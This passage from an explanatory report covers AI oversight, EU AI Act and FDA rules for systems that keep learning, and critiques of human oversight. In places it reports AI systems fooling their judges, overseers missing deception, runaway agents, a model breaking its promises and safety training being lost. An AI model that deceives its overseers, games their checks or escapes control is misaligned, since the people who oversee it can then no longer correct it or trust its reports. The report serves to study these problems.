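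Carro and colleagues found some support for mixing models. When seven AI judges drawn from five different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Seven copies of one model gained no accuracy from discussion, and a copy in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct view than to correct a wrong one. The researchers had also given the mixed judges different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

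Human spot checks are more independent, but they help only where people can see what the AI missed. In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9% that it got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. The best practical combination reached 69.3%, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was no guide to which questions people should answer. People also caught few of the dangerous commands missed by the classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers.

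A supervisor can also measure how often checkers make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through one round at most about 15% of the time, and three independent rounds about 0.3% of the time. A blind spot that affects every round would make the three-round figure far too low.

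Measuring an AI overseer's error rates requires cases where people already know the answer. If the overseer makes no mistakes on 300 such cases, chosen at random from its work, a supervisor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. This avoids part of the circularity of using AI to oversee AI, because the supervisor does not need to understand how the overseer reaches its verdicts. Comprehension audits could test whether the people who choose and grade the cases still understand the work.

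But the result applies only to work like the test cases, and it can go out of date. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the judge never changed, yet it became less accurate as the solver learned to fool it. Supervisors therefore have to retest an overseer on fresh cases whenever the system it watches has learned more. Deception is especially hard to test for because people have to invent most of the cases. An overseer that catches nine out of ten planted lies may catch far fewer of the lies that a more capable system chooses for itself.

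## Laws and company rules that require oversight of learning systems

Retesting an AI overseer takes time and money, so a company may neglect it unless made to do it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams, scores people for credit or helps in robot-assisted surgery.

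### What EU law demands of a supervisor

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the main rule. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
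- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

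These rules address visibility, judgement and only part of reversal, because overriding an output does not remove what the system has learned from it. They set no minimum for coverage. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act treats oversight as effective, a claim "asserted without evidence", and leaves technical standards bodies to work out what oversight means.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Predictive policing is one example of where this can happen. Article 15(5) requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and expect difficulties in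 putting it into practice.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Date of application |
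|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 26 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
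| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The Omnibus also weakened a rule already in force, which required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what effective oversight involves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU postponed the requirements without fixing them.

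Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A hiring system on sale in November 2027 could learn to behave quite differently by 2029 without anyone redesigning it, and regulators would have to decide whether that learning counted as a significant change in design.

### Approving changes before they happen

Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

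The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that learn continuously, which nobody could sell if the law treated every update as substantial. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the developer must also have assessed them in advance.

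The exception gives developers a reason to define the range of planned changes broadly, since a wider range means fewer new assessments. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the developer does the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. The same company can therefore decide how far its system may change and confirm that the range is acceptable, although authorities can investigate later.

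The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method for medical devices, but reviews the plan itself. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the agency explains them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the company intends to make, and whether software or people will make them.
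2. **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the system, test the result and release it, including the standards a new version must meet.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan cannot give the company general permission to improve the device, and the device must keep its intended use.

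### A diagnostic system that retrains on hospital data

Suppose a hospital uses a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The system found 92% of bleeds when it was approved. Its plan lets the company retrain it every three months on the hospital's new scans and release any version that passes a test.

| Change | Under the EU AI Act | Under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the planned limits | No new assessment | No new application |
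| Retraining that takes performance outside those limits | New assessment if compliance is affected | New application if safety or effectiveness could be significantly affected |
| Looking for tumours as well as bleeds | New assessment | New application |

The first row is safe only if the test is good, and the hospital's own records make a poor test. Radiologists see the system's verdict before they write their reports, and those reports become the labels for retraining. Among 1,000 patients with bleeds, the system finds 920 and misses 80. If the radiologists accept all its correct findings and catch 50 of the ones it missed, 30 bleeding patients enter the records as healthy. The next version will learn from those 30 mistakes. A test based on the same records would also give the present system a score of

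920 ÷ 970 = 94.8%

instead of its true 92%. Article 15's rule on feedback loops is meant to prevent this kind of error. The company could avoid it by keeping a separate set of scans for testing, with labels from follow-up examinations or from radiologists who have not seen the system's verdicts.

The plan must also specify what to compare each version with. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, eight updates over two years could reduce the detection rate from 92% to 84%, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the one regulators approved would prevent this.

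A bad version can pass a small test by luck. Suppose the plan requires a version to find at least 90% of bleeds. A version with a true detection rate of 88% has about a 23% chance of passing on 200 bleeds, but only about a 0.3% chance on 2,000. If the company tests eight such versions, each on a fresh set of 200, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set the pass mark.

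Several people can supervise a learning system over different timescales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the radiologist who corrects one patient's report, the developer who watches for declining performance across many patients, and the compliance officer who can require retraining. The radiologist is the most visible supervisor but cannot tell from single cases that the system is slowly getting worse.

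An update that improves one system can make another work less well. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates the risk of surgery and another uses those ratings to trigger alarms about patients on the ward. An update within the approved plan makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's developers tested it with the old ratings, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. It may be that neither system has had a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should check how the two work together.

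### A certificate for a version that no longer exists

The older approach is to certify one frozen version. It suits products that stay the same, because people use the same version that inspectors tested. Each update to a learning system changes its weights, so the old test results no longer describe the system in use. If every update needed its own certificate, a coding model updated as often as Cursor's would need about 1,750 a year.

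Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that when a model is updated, losing its certification costs more than the computing power. They propose a way to keep the certified file while the model learns. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 possible values, scaled to fit the weights. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, a weight stored as 0.3 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 and still round to 0.3. Their method adds new knowledge by moving weights only within these ranges, so rounding the weights always recovers the certified file, and an operator can remove the update by subtracting it.

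Keeping the original file would let a hospital return at any time to the version that inspectors approved, but people use the updated model. In one series of updates, scores on three of four general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on the fourth fell by 13.7. The researchers therefore do not claim that tests of the original file apply to the updated model.

Certifying the process of change, as the FDA does, is a better fit, but it requires people to describe acceptable changes in advance. That is feasible for a system that only looks for bleeding in scans, but much harder for an agent that writes its own notes and tools, because nobody can list what it might learn. Goemans and colleagues warn that continual learning could weaken rules based on testing before release, since a safe model could lose its safety training by accident or through data from malicious users. The JRC,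 the European Commission's research centre, has examined ways to measure when a modified general-purpose model has changed enough that regulators should treat it as new. One is to compare the two versions' answers, which would detect a change only if the test questions covered it.

### Responsibility without control

Some critics object to relying on human supervisors at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed software look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who operate it.

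Madeleine Clare Elish named this shift in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Accident investigators criticised both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

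Evidence from public services supports part of Green's argument. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. More frequent overrides are not necessarily better. In Kentucky, judges received risk scores for people awaiting trial. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with a similar moderate risk.

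People can also contribute information that the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, while the supervisor of an AI agent often has no comparable information.

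Defenders of oversight can also point out that supervisors do more than catch errors. Courts and regulators can question a named person with real authority, and people affected by a decision can appeal to that person. EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human reconsider them. An appeal can correct a decision even if the first reviewer approved it carelessly.

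Appeals do not necessarily correct the system, though. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to claim debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income. Tribunal members ruled from 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The government did not challenge those rulings in court, but it kept using the method until late 2019, so people who appealed could win while the same mistake still affected others. A learning system would also repeat such a mistake unless somebody used successful appeals to correct its training.

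Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. He does not propose removing people, so an agency could still have a named overseer. His proposal is a stronger safeguard than Article 14's list of things a person must be able to do. A hospital could meet Green's standard by testing whether its radiologists catch planted errors. Responsibility for gradual decline in the system should then rest with whoever can halt or retrain it, not with the radiologist.

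### Limits on AI that improves AI

The hypothetical research agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027. Speeding up the training of language models is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and CERRE notes that the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. AI companies therefore set many of their own limits on using AI to build better AI.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

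In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. The continuing research may be one reason the effect is so small. On this estimate, the delay's value depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic improves its safeguards in the meantime.

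The 14-day wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successors. Two weeks would have been enough to notice the UK AI Security Institute's runaway agents, but not the incident that Anthropic discovered seven months later. The wait is voluntary, so the company can shorten it if a competitor gets ahead.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in THE Journal, describes a draft code for Microsoft's models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Getting a model to follow such a code is harder than writing one; the late version of o3, for example, broke its promises.

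In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

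A narrower ban would be easier to justify but hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the research that Claude already leads at Anthropic counts as AI building better AI. They could exempt work that a person has approved, much as the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed. Regulators would then need to check that the approvers understood the work, perhaps through the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.
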